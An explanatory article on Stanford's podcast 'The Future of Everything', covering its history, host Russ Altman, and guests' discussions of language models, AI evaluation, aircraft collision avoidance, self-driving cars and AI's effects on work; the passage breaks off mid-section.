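# Russ Altman's podcast "The Future of Everything" and its conversations on AI

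## What is "The Future of Everything", and who is its host?

"The Future of Everything" is an interview programme from Stanford University's School of Engineering. Each week its host, the bioengineer and physician Russ Altman, talks for about half an hour with a researcher, nearly always a Stanford colleague, about that person's work and where it may lead. Subjects range from batteries and bird flight to dress codes. The programme has covered artificial intelligence since early 2017, and guests on the topic have included computer scientists who build AI models, engineers who test them, scholars of law and policy, and doctors who want to use them on patients.

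### From satellite radio to podcast

Altman told The Stanford Daily that he had the idea after the 2016 US presidential election, when he concluded that the public had a mistaken picture of scientists and universities (*‘The Future of Everything’ podcast makes science more relatable*, 2025). People were questioning researchers' motives as well as their research, and he thought a podcast could take listeners behind the scenes to hear what those motives were. According to Stanford Video's *SiriusXM at Stanford*, the American subscription radio company SiriusXM first approached Stanford about a whole channel that the university would programme. The result was a smaller joint venture, Stanford Radio, with two shows on an existing channel.

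"The Future of Everything" first aired at 11 a.m. Eastern Time on 11 February 2017, on SiriusXM's Insight channel (121). The guests were Jennifer Granick, a civil liberties lawyer who talked about data security, and Marc Salit, who works on measuring genomes. Stanford Report, the university's news service, called the venture a pilot and described the shows as "living room conversations" for a general audience. Altman's programme alternated Saturdays with School's In, a show about education, and each hour was repeated on Sunday. Each hour had two segments, and in each segment Altman gave a short monologue and then talked with a guest for about twenty minutes. Stanford also put the conversations online for free after broadcast, usually as two separate podcast episodes.

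The show became mainly a podcast in early 2020. Stanford's description of a live taping in December 2018, preserved in Ubook's *Stanford Radio*, already used the word "podcast". On 10 January 2020, an episode summary in Stanford Engineering's *The Future of Everything* sent listeners to Sirius XM's channel 121, apparently for the last time. Four days later, Stanford HAI's *The Future of Everything* (2020), a notice from the university's AI institute, marked the 100th episode of a "podcast and radio show". One more summary mentioned Sirius XM in April, and after that the usual wording was "Stanford Engineering's podcast".

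The channel itself did not last much longer. By March 2020 SiriusXM was using channel 121 for programmes about Covid-19, and on 18 September CNN took it over for documentary series (Venta, 2020, *CNN To Launch Third SiriusXM Channel Dedicated To Their Docuseries*). Stanford Engineering now directs listeners only to podcast platforms. This suggests that the show left satellite radio in the first months of 2020, and nothing indicates that it returned.

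The present show keeps the half-hour segment from the old radio hour and drops the rest. New episodes come out on Fridays, and most run 30 to 40 minutes. Listeners can send in questions, and recent conversations end with a round of quick questions called "Future in a Minute". The programme has won two Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet.

Episode counts differ between sources. Stanford announced the 300th episode for 7 November 2025. The Stanford Daily reported in February of that year that the show had 300 episodes, but later in the same article described it as approaching that number. Podcast directories list higher numbers. Podurama's *The Future of Everything podcast* numbered an episode of 17 October 2025 as 345, three weeks before the official 300th, and another directory's copy of Stanford Engineering's *The Future of Everything* had 377 items in May 2026.

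The difference comes mostly from re-runs. Stanford regularly re-releases older episodes, usually with "Best of" in the title, and directories count every item, including trailers. PodM8's thirteen entries from 24 January to 11 April 2025 are eight new conversations, four re-runs and a trailer. At that rate, it would take a little over two years to accumulate the nearly fifty extra items that the directories showed by November 2025. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of The Future of Everything* is consistent with this estimate, since it includes a re-run from July 2023. Re-runs carry the date of their re-release, which matters to anyone using the show as a record of what experts thought about AI, because the conversation may be one or more years older.

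### Russ Altman

Altman earned an undergraduate degree at Harvard, then an MD and a PhD in medical information sciences at Stanford, where he has spent his career. According to Stanford HAI's *Russ Altman*, he is now the Kenneth Fong Professor of Bioengineering, Genetics, Medicine and Biomedical Data Science, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He works in biomedical informatics, the use of computers to make sense of biological and medical data, and is best known for his work on drug response. His laboratory studies how genetic differences between people change a drug's effects, and it analyses biological molecules to understand side effects and drug interactions. In 2000 he helped start PharmGKB, a database on genes and drug response.

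Altman also does this work outside the laboratory. He lists himself in *Russ B. Altman, MD, PhD* as an attending physician on a consultation service for pharmacogenomics, the branch of medicine that considers a patient's genes when choosing drugs. He also co-founded Personalis, a NASDAQ-listed genomics company, and has chaired the board of scientists that advises the head of the US Food and Drug Administration.

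Altman brings professional experience to the podcast's conversations on AI, especially medical AI. He is an associate director and senior fellow of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which promotes AI that extends human abilities and serves its users and society. He is also faculty director of AI100, a hundred-year study that periodically reviews the state of the field. In October 2025 he testified before a US Senate committee about AI in health care.

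### How he interviews

Altman prepares lightly for his interviews. He told The Stanford Daily that he "basically Google stalks" the guest the night before, mainly to settle on an opening question, which is usually some version of why a talented person who could be doing anything chose to do this. He then asks guests to break their work down for "regular people" and stops them when they use a term that a listener may not know. In 2017 he told Stanford Report that twenty-five years of teaching had been his "biggest warm-up" for the job.

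A November 2019 conversation with Stephen Quake, a bioengineer who pioneered the detection of DNA in the blood, shows how this works. Stanford Engineering printed part of it. Altman begins with a monologue that describes DNA as a long string of beads, which a cell uses roughly as a computer uses a program. He then asks what drove Quake's interest. Quake starts to explain that a doctor recommended amniocentesis, a prenatal genetic test, when his wife was pregnant. Altman cuts in to say that the test involves putting a needle into the uterus to draw off fluid, and that it is risky. Quake then talks about the needle and the danger to the baby, and says he thought there must be a safer way to answer the same genetic question, which turned out to be looking for the baby's DNA in the mother's blood. Altman guesses that there cannot be much of it. Quake answers that it makes up only a few percent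 of the DNA there, which is why the measurement was so hard to make.

The guess about quantity is typical of Altman, who likes to offer his guests a simple picture or a hunch and let them correct it. The Stanford Daily describes him doing this with Michael Rau, a theatre scholar who had staged a performance in which actors followed a script prompted by AI. Altman asked whether the system worked like a road, with the AI keeping the person on a set path, or like a tree, where each reply could lead somewhere different. Rau said it was a bit of both. An analogy used this way helps explain the subject because the guest has to say where it fails.

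### AI on the programme

AI was at first one of many engineering subjects on the show. Stanford Engineering's *The Future of Everything* lists 2017 episodes on robotics, social networks and chips modelled on the brain, along with a live taping on AI and self-driving cars with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the mechanical engineer Chris Gerdes. Over the next three years the episodes moved towards applications, most of them built on machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An episode on hiring came out in December 2018, followed by episodes on health care, autism diagnosis, criminal justice and virtual assistants in 2019, and on teaching software and aircraft safety in 2020. By 2021 AI had its own topic label in Stanford Engineering's *The Future of Everything Podcast*. In 2023 Percy Liang explained language models,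 which are trained to predict the next word of a text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. More recently AI has come up in episodes about other subjects. Three of the four new conversations that Stanford Engineering released between the start of October and early November 2026 have a chapter on AI, though their titles are about emotions, climate change beliefs and brain development.

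### A showcase, and what that means for AI

Altman says he wants the podcast to "showcase to the world" Stanford's scientists, engineers and scholars. Jill Wu, a director of public relations, described it to The Stanford Daily as a chance to share how the university's research affects the world. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who discussed addiction on the show, praised Altman's probing questions, curiosity and humour, and added that "there are no gotcha-moments".

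This friendly approach has considerable advantages. Guests who don't expect hostile questions will explain their work at length, as technical subjects require, and admit what they haven't worked out. Altman also knows enough medicine and computing to ask follow-up questions that a general reporter might not. Some guests still voice criticism. In 2019 the computer scientist Monica Lam used her episode to complain that a few companies held too much power over virtual assistants. Sharad Goel, who builds tools to assess risk in criminal justice, warned that algorithms should inform a judge's decision but not make it. Stanford Engineering included both criticisms in its publicity for the show.

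The format lacks a second expert with a reason to disagree. In 2019, for instance, Dennis Wall described computer models he had developed to detect autism from short home videos of a child at play. A conventional diagnosis takes ten hours or more of a specialist's observation, while Wall's method can take as little as four minutes. A sceptical colleague would want to know how often the models are wrong, for which children, and whether anyone besides Wall has checked. Altman is well able to ask these questions, but the answers would still come from Wall. Most of the AI episodes have the same limitation, because one person presents his or her own research.

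The choice of guests narrows the range further. Stanford Report said the show would occasionally feature guests from industry and the public sector, but those who have appeared often have a Stanford connection. Two data scientists who appeared together, one from the health company Grand Rounds and one from LinkedIn, had both graduated from Stanford in Altman's field. Toomas Ilves, a former president of Estonia who discussed digital government, was a visiting fellow at the university's Hoover Institution. Guests who are professors can also have commercial interests. Jure Leskovec, who explained recommendation engines in 2017, was then chief scientist of Pinterest, which depends on them.

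Altman's own ties to his guests are closest on AI. He has interviewed John Etchemendy, a co-director of Stanford HAI, where Altman is an associate director. In April 2020 Howard Wolf hosted the programme and Altman was the guest, discussing a conference on AI and Covid-19 that he had helped to lead. Stanford HAI also lists a 2023 collection on generative AI to which Altman contributed alongside three past or future guests, Li, Liang and the political philosopher Rob Reich, and a 2022 white paper that he wrote with another guest, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Because of these ties, guest and host often share assumptions that an outsider might have asked them to defend. The ties are not improper, and they would be hard to avoid at a single university.

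Whether that matters depends on what a listener wants to find out. Altman set out to show why scientists do their work, and a warm conversation with the scientist is probably the best way to do that. He also hopes to reach more people who distrust science, and some of them may find an interview between colleagues, on a podcast their university produces, less convincing than he does. With AI, the main doubts are usually about whether a system works, how often it fails and what will happen once millions of people use it, rather than about the guest's motives. A sincere guest who explains things clearly can still be wrong about those questions.

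## How do guests say AI models work, and how can they be tested?

Percy Liang, a computer scientist who runs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the programme's fullest explanation of language models on 1 December 2023. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. In Stanford Engineering's transcript of the episode, *The future of AI Chat*, Liang says his group coined the term two years earlier because "language model" had become too narrow, as similar models now handled images and protein sequences. He also says that developers used to collect data and train a separate model for each task, but could now spend a huge sum on one model and reuse it.

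### Predicting the next word

Developers begin training with as much text from the internet as they can get. Liang lists Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web, along with Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers and books, some of which raise copyright problems. Earlier systems needed examples made specifically for training, such as pairs of questions and answers, or photographs of cats and dogs.

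Liang's figures for the amount of training text are inconsistent. He put a typical training set at one or two trillion tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and guessed that a word takes about 2.5 tokens. Two trillion tokens would then make 0.8 trillion words, but he went on to speak of "tens of trillions". Even if every token were a whole word, there would be at most two trillion words. The mistake doesn't affect Altman's point that no human has ever read nearly that much.

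The text goes into a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The network turns a sequence of words into a prediction by doing an enormous number of multiplications using adjustable numbers called parameters. Liang used 100 billion as a round figure for the number of parameters; GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion. The parameters all start at random values. During training, the model receives part of a text and predicts the next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more likely next time.

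Liang admitted that this task seems mundane, but a model has to capture a lot about the world to do it well. Completing the sentence "Stanford was founded in" requires knowing something about Stanford. Altman asked how far back the model looks. Liang said that this distance, called the context length, had grown from about a thousand tokens to ten thousand, and that developers were now looking at 100,000, which at his ratio is about 40,000 words. Most words depend on the words near them, as in Altman's example that he and Liang are meeting at noon to have lunch. But to name the murderer at the end of a mystery, a model may need a clue from the first chapter.

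### Learning from human preferences

A second stage of training, which Liang called alignment or reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model follow instructions. The developer gives the model an instruction, has it produce a few answers and asks a person which is best. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely and answers like the others less likely. A team of people makes this choice over and over, and the model gradually becomes more polite, more truthful and less likely to produce racist or toxic text.

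Altman guessed that the second stage must add its own set of parameters. Liang corrected him, explaining that training continues on the same model and adjusts its existing parameters to suit a new objective. The usual method also uses a separate model to predict which answer people would prefer, since people can't rate every answer, but that model only helps with training.

"Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing on AI safety, where it covers the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A model can go through Liang's second stage and still behave in ways its developers don't want.

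### Why models make things up

Altman asked what happens when a model hallucinates, or states something false as if it were fact. Liang replied that a model trained only on sequences of words has no notion of truth. It also has to produce sentences that aren't in its training data, because a model that could only repeat the data would have learned nothing. The same ability lets a model write a new play or invent a medical finding, so Liang resisted the idea that hallucination is bad in itself. He said developers need to control it, so that a model asked to answer truthfully from a medical source doesn't make things up, and that the alignment stage greatly reduces it.

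A model that knows a lot can still hallucinate, so the AA-Omniscience test, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), has one score for accuracy and another for avoiding hallucination. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That rank doesn't measure how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives false answers to the other 40, while the second answers "I don't know." Their accuracy is the same, but a user can rely only on the second model's answers.

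### HELM and the trouble with grading

Researchers used to choose a task, such as translation, and build a system to do it. With a foundation model, Liang said, the model comes first and researchers then have to find out what it can do. To help with this, his centre released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in December 2022. The team collected about 40 scenarios in which people might use a model, such as answering questions or summarising documents, and ran about 30 models through them, for about 1,200 combinations of model and scenario. The team assessed accuracy as well as bias, toxicity, efficiency and robustness, meaning how well a model handles things like typing errors.

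HELM also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each, it is well calibrated when 90 of them are right. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who relies on its confidence will accept 30 wrong answers while expecting 10. A weaker model that is right 60% of the time and gives its confidence as 60% may be safer to use, because the user knows when to check. Liang reported that models were often confident in wrong answers, and that the problem grew as they became more accurate.

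HELM's main limitation was that most of its original tests were multiple choice, because a computer can mark those cheaply. But people ask models for essays, legal analysis and medical advice, and Liang estimated that an expert could need an hour to assess one such answer properly. Even having people read the summaries in HELM was expensive. Liang had also worked with colleagues on AlpacaEval, in which a model grades models' answers. He thought this was somewhat informative but worried that the grading model might be biased.

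Testers have since moved partway towards the harder kind of question. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its main index to include coding tasks that count as passed only if the person in charge of the software would accept the change. The firm now draws 60% of the index from tests with private questions or withheld answers. Secrecy helps because, if developers collect whatever is on the web for training, as Liang describes, a published test may end up in the training data. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

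### Grading the companies

Liang's group had also wanted to measure whether companies develop AI responsibly. That depends not only on the model but also on where the data came from, who prepared it and what happens after release. The group found that companies disclosed too little for anyone to judge, so it decided to measure disclosure first, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 2023 edition scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company disclosed its data sources, the labour practices behind its data, its computing power and a way for users to report problems.

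The best score was 54 out of 100, which Altman called "not very good," and the lowest were in the tens. Liang was more forgiving and compared the exercise to a pop quiz, because the companies hadn't known it was coming. He thought they could easily improve on many indicators, and that some of these improvements would help their business, although he didn't expect them to reveal every secret about their training data. The index had irritated the companies more than HELM had.

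Liang hoped the companies would do better the next year after seeing these numbers, and they did. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and the top score reached 85. The average then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though Stanford (2025) gives it as 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

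Changes in method partly explain the fall. The 2025 team changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. It also scored four new companies, all of which did badly; without them the average would have been close to 50. But some companies had clearly become less open. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second to fifth and sixth. Public scoring seems to have encouraged companies to be open for a year, and after that mainly those that wanted to be known for openness.

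### Open and closed models

Altman ended the interview by asking about the advantages and disadvantages of open models, and Liang described a spectrum. EleutherAI, a research organisation that publishes its models, code and training data, is at the open end. Meta's Llama models were in the middle. Anyone could download their parameters, or weights, but Meta did not release the training data. Models like these are called open-weight. At the closed end, users send a question to the company's computers and get back an answer, but never receive the model itself.

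Liang said that users of an open model know better what they are running, can adapt it to their needs, and can keep private data on their own machines. A closed model gives its developer more control, since the company can forbid uses such as disinformation, watch for them and try to stop them. Altman suggested that closed models might also be more secure, because people with bad intentions can't inspect them. Liang answered that the safeguards on closed models can fail too, and gave an example from computer security. Much of the internet relies on OpenSSL, encryption software whose code anyone can read and check for weaknesses. A company that relies on secrecy, however, is in trouble once someone leaks its methods or works them out.

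Liang conceded that models are not code and that only some of these principles apply to them. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading a line of OpenSSL, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading 100 billion numbers. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, its maintainers publish a correction for everyone to install, while a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The comparison works better as an argument for publishing how developers build and test their models. Liang is not neutral, since, as Altman pointed out, he has pioneered open models.

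Publishing the weights doesn't achieve that kind of openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla favours open software, so it had no reason to understate how open these releases were. On the transparency index, the five open-weight companies outscored the eight closed ones on average, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half.

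How much quality users give up by choosing an open model depends on the test. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open models about four months behind the closed ones, and only three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The gap widened to 12 points when Artificial Analysis introduced a harder index the following month. The choice between open and closed models also affects competition between companies, which the economist Susan Athey discussed on the programme.

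### Keeping aircraft apart

Long before chatbots, engineers were testing systems that can kill people when they fail. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies aeronautics at Stanford, came on the show in June 2020 to talk about one of them, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. He advises people building such systems to model the likelihood of the full range of outcomes and plan accordingly, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the episode, *Transportation and AI* (2020).

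The older system, TCAS, projects both aircraft forward in a straight line and assumes that the pilot will respond in a standard way. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this approach failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS didn't reverse its instruction to the other aircraft, and the two collided.

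ACAS X replaces the fixed rules with probabilities and penalties. A near-collision has a very large penalty and an alert has a small one, because pilots stop trusting a system that alerts them unnecessarily. For each situation, the designers' program calculates the expected penalty of every possible instruction by adding the penalty for the alert to the penalties for the situations that might come next, each multiplied by its probability. It then selects the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

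Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. If the chance of collision is 5% without an alert, the expected penalty for staying silent is 500. If telling the pilot to climb cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 10 for the alert plus 10 for the remaining risk, or 20, so the system should give that instruction. If the chance without an alert is only 0.05%, the expected penalty is 5 for staying silent and at least 10 for any alert, so the system should stay silent.

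A flight can unfold in more ways than there are particles in the universe. Dynamic programming, the method Kochenderfer explained on the show, avoids going through them one by one by starting at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and working backwards. The cost of 20 in the example becomes the value of that situation. The program uses that value to work out the best action one step earlier, then repeats the process for each earlier step. In 2012 the calculation took ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions of the aircraft once a second and looks up the answer in the table.

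Designers then have to check the table against situations that their model may have got wrong. According to the episode summary, this often takes billions of simulations. If a system completes a number of random trials without failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion therefore takes about three billion trials without failure. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, reports that the system has been through billions of virtual flight hours. ACAS X is now an international standard, with versions for airliners, helicopters and drones.

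### Self-driving cars, a forecast and its test

Autonomous driving is harder than autonomous flight because roads are full of people who behave unpredictably. Mac Schwager, a Stanford roboticist who appeared in January 2023, also gives each robot a quantity to minimise, but on the road each driver's quantity depends on what the others do, which makes driving a game in the mathematical sense. The car has to infer what other drivers want from how they move. According to Stanford Engineering's *Mac Schwager*, he predicted that autonomous cars would become safer than human drivers but said "we're not quite there right now". He recalled, without being sure of the exact numbers, that their accident rate per mile had been twice the human rate, although they were less often legally at fault. He guessed that they confused the people around them by driving so cautiously. Altman said he had tailgated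 two Google cars because it infuriated him that they kept to the speed limit.

Schwager's main concern was the neural networks that cars use to see, because they fail rarely and in bizarre ways. One fleet kept stopping on an empty country road, and engineers discovered that the cars were reacting to a picture of a stop sign on a lawyers' billboard. To detect unfamiliar situations like this one, he suggested training about five networks for the same task and having them vote. If they disagree, the car has probably encountered something unlike their training data. However, networks trained on similar data could all make the same mistake, and all five might have misread the billboard as a real stop sign.

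In October 2024 Marco Pavone, another Stanford specialist in autonomous vehicles, said in Stanford Engineering's *The future of autonomous vehicles* that foundation models give cars some general knowledge of how the world works. People can learn to drive in a few hours because they already have this knowledge, he said. His group also fed US crash reports into a language model to create realistic simulated emergencies, a use Altman had suspected might be possible. Pavone explained that engineers set a safety requirement based on how often a failure might happen and how bad it would be. They then try to make the car drive itself as often as possible while still meeting that requirement.

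Schwager's prediction has since come true for at least one company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) breaks the results down by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

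The institute's paper, *Rise of the machines*, also bears on Schwager's guess about caution. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. So the cars aren't rear-ended more often than human drivers, at least not now, but the smaller improvement is what one would expect if people still find them hard to anticipate.

Waymo's own analysis covers far more driving, over 270 million miles up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Waymo was assessing its own product, but the institute found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objected in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so its past crash record may not reliably show how safe its current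 cars are.

On 11 November 2026, five days after three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The state cited that incident and another in which a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had already done so once that year, after similar incidents in May, but its corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these events would not appear in its crash figures. Schwager's forecast therefore holds for Waymo's service on city streets, where it still gives more than half a million rides a week, but it's too early to say the same of freeways or of other companies' cars. Chris Gerdes discussed the separate question of what the rules for such cars should be on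 the show.

### Two kinds of test

A collision-avoidance system is comparatively easy to test because everyone agrees on what failure means. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer says that aviation defines safety physically, as avoiding "metal hitting metal". ACAS X also chooses from only a short list of instructions, and a computer can check immediately whether a simulated flight ended badly. A general-purpose model is harder to test because it can receive any question and give any answer. Whether the answer is harmful may depend on who is asking, and experts may disagree about whether it is correct.

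This makes the same statistics take far longer to collect. To show that a model gives bad medical advice less than once in a thousand times, testers would need about 3,000 answers without a bad one. At Liang's estimate of an hour per answer, doctors would need about 3,000 hours to check them, and the result would apply only to the kinds of question tested. An automatic grader would be quicker, but it would also need to be tested.

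Kochenderfer now also works on language models. In both fields, he says, engineers may run huge numbers of simulations before they find one failure, and they can never be certain that the simulation left nothing out. He recommends starting small after the simulations, learning from real use and expanding gradually, as he said Waymo had done. Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, but its cars still went into closed construction zones.

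## What do guests expect AI to do to work, democracy and government?

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford mechanical engineer, was confident in 2017 that self-driving cars would soon match the best human drivers, but he thought it would be harder to decide what rules they should follow. In *The future of artificial intelligence and self-driving cars*, a live taping released on 6 May that year, he asked whether engineers should program a car to do what people do or what the law says. Drivers like Altman would tailgate a car that kept to the speed limit, but a company that programmed its cars to speed with the traffic would be deciding in advance to break the law.

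Gerdes also expected the technology to spread "much faster than people realize", and worried about whether everyone could afford it. Nine years later, Waymo runs a regular driverless taxi service in several American cities, but such services are still unavailable to most people.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who shared the stage with him, wanted AI to act as a "guardian angel" in health care. She was working on sensors for senior living facilities that would track how residents moved, ate, slept and socialised, to help doctors detect conditions such as dementia early. Li liked that the sensors would watch continuously without interrupting anyone's life, though a resident might object to such constant monitoring. She also called for more basic research, including in law and moral philosophy, to guide how people live with machines.

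### Human-centered AI

Li later co-directed Stanford HAI with John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost. She told New America (2019) that the groundwork began in early 2017, when society was becoming aware of a technology that had started to affect people's lives, and that the institute opened in spring 2019. Etchemendy gave another reason for the institute on the programme in April 2020. He said technology companies were working "fast and furious" on AI, but none could bring together neuroscientists, doctors, lawyers and social scientists as a university can.

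In Stanford Engineering's *John Etchemendy*, Etchemendy explains that HAI looks to human intelligence for ideas about building better AI, studies how AI affects society, and develops tools that extend what people can do instead of replacing them. He called the first a bet. The neural networks of 2020 needed huge amounts of data, did only narrow tasks and could fail bizarrely after a thousand successes, and he expected neuroscience and psychology to inspire the next generation. The bet has not succeeded so far, since the language models that Percy Liang described overcame the narrowness mainly with more data and computing power.

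Altman asked whether it would be honest to tell truck drivers that AI would "augment" them. "Not being completely honest," Etchemendy replied. He expected AI to eliminate some kinds of job, though more slowly than people feared, and the total number of jobs to grow, as it had in earlier technological revolutions. He thought long-haul truck drivers might be gone within five or ten years, leaving local drivers who could sleep at home. More than six years later, people still drive trucks across the country, though the ten years don't end until 2030.

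Etchemendy's weakest point was retraining. He had worked on computer-assisted education for about 35 years and called it a disappointment, because the people who most need teaching often need a person to motivate them. He hoped AI that could notice when a student was lost or bored would do better.

Etchemendy argued that when governments regulate a technology, they should judge each use separately. He is from a Basque family, and he imagined a facial recognition system that couldn't recognise Basques. If Stanford used it to unlock his office, he would be shut out, but if the government used it for surveillance, he would be glad it couldn't recognise him.

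### Electricity, software and the next bottleneck

Altman discussed the economy again in 2025, before a live audience in New York, with Li and two Stanford economists, Susan Athey and Neale Mahoney. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of the innovation economy*, Athey compared AI with electricity and the personal computer. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because nearly every industry can use them. She said they can transform some workplaces long before they raise national growth, because removing one bottleneck exposes another. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until its owners rearranged the floor around smaller motors.

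Athey thought software had been one of these bottlenecks. A few years ago, a bank in Wisconsin that wanted to use machine learning would have struggled to hire people and organise its data, and she might have advised against a big investment. A restaurant that kept its records on paper was too small to justify the cost. AI that writes code could make the investment worthwhile for both. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, over 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

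Cheap software does not remove the other obstacles to adopting AI. Athey said developers could already build an AI assistant that would help poorly trained nurses, but she did not expect to see it around the world a year later. A hospital has to choose a product, persuade the nurses to use it and train them. These steps are a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals, but a weaker reason to expect it in work that people can hand to a chatbot without asking their employer. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

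### Who will lose their jobs?

Mahoney joked that he had "no clue" which jobs AI would disrupt but knew exactly what to do about it. He borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before they know their place in it. He argued that people should agree on a safety net now, while nobody knows whose skills AI will devalue. His example was health insurance, which many Americans lose along with their jobs. He called this crazy already, and thought it would be far worse if five or ten per cent of people lost their main occupation to AI.

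The argument gets weaker as people learn whose jobs AI is likely to threaten. A translator already has more reason to worry than a plumber, and people who feel safe may be less willing to pay for insurance they don't expect to use. This strengthens Mahoney's case for acting early, but also means some of the opportunity may already have passed.

Mahoney was more hopeful about gradual change. He cited the economist David Autor's finding that about 70% of today's occupations did not exist seventy years ago. That averages one percentage point a year, so losing a tenth of jobs in two or three years would be much faster. Mahoney said that when American factory towns lost jobs to Chinese competition and automation, the losses were fast and concentrated, and the effects were devastating. He did not know which pattern AI would follow.

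Athey suggested that governments could create demand for work that societies need more of, such as childcare, nursing and elder care, and that AI could help people move into it. Altman, who knew she had spent two years in government, asked how that would go. She admitted it was "really hard", and that it was scary to think of government becoming less functional when the country might need its leadership more.

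Li objected that people talking about AI jump to the word "replacement". A nurse in a nursing home does hundreds of tasks a day, she said, and AI will help with some of them without taking over the whole job. But if AI takes over a third of each nurse's work, the home can either give residents more attention or employ fewer nurses. In 2020, Etchemendy had described something like the second outcome as a benefit, because an ageing population would need fewer carers to look after more people.

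### The price of AI

Altman asked Athey, who had worked at the Justice Department, whether an innovation economy always ends in monopoly. She said that large scale often favours a few firms but that even a little competition is much better than none. A dominant firm can charge the rest of the economy a toll, as credit card companies do on every payment, which eventually slows everyone else's innovation. She therefore defended open models, which some people had wanted to hold back out of fear. A free model that is "pretty good" lowers the price of AI for every business, including those that never use it.

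Her greatest concern was for smaller countries that buy AI from abroad. The price of AI can determine whether a worker gains from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation cuts a worker's wage from 100 to 80. If cheap AI also reduces the cost of the goods the worker buys from 100 to 70, the worker can buy about 14% more. If equally capable AI is expensive and the goods still cost 95, the worker can buy about 16% less.

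### Li's call for science over science fiction

Li had a start-up by 2025, and Altman asked whether she worried about premature regulation. She answered that a parent has to teach a child to use a stove even though fire is dangerous, and that innovation and guardrails need a "healthy balance". HAI advised governments to rely on data rather than science fiction, by which Li meant predictions that AI would cause human extinction. It also advised them to invest in universities and the public sector, and to be pragmatic rather than ideological, which Li said meant using existing regulators where possible, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care.

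Most of this continues what she said in 2017. That December she told GZERO Media (2017) that machines have no independent goals or values, and her "guardian angel" was also a tool to help people care for others. She also still supports public research. In October 2025 she, Etchemendy and two colleagues published an essay, listed by Stanford HAI, arguing that universities must reclaim AI research for the public good.

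What she said about government did change. In 2017 she wanted lawyers and philosophers to help society prepare, and in 2025 she also warned against rules based on the wrong fears. Her start-up doesn't fully explain the change, since she was already a chief scientist at Google in 2017. By 2025, California and Washington had also begun to argue over actual AI laws, which gave her something specific to object to.

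### Paralegals and junior attorneys

Arvind Karunakaran, who studies work and organisations at Stanford, came on the programme in September 2024 with evidence from a corporate law firm. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI at work*, he describes how the firm gave its paralegals a language model made for legal work. The paralegals spent much of their time drafting contracts and non-disclosure agreements, and the firm hoped the tool would speed this up and free them for legal research and client meetings.

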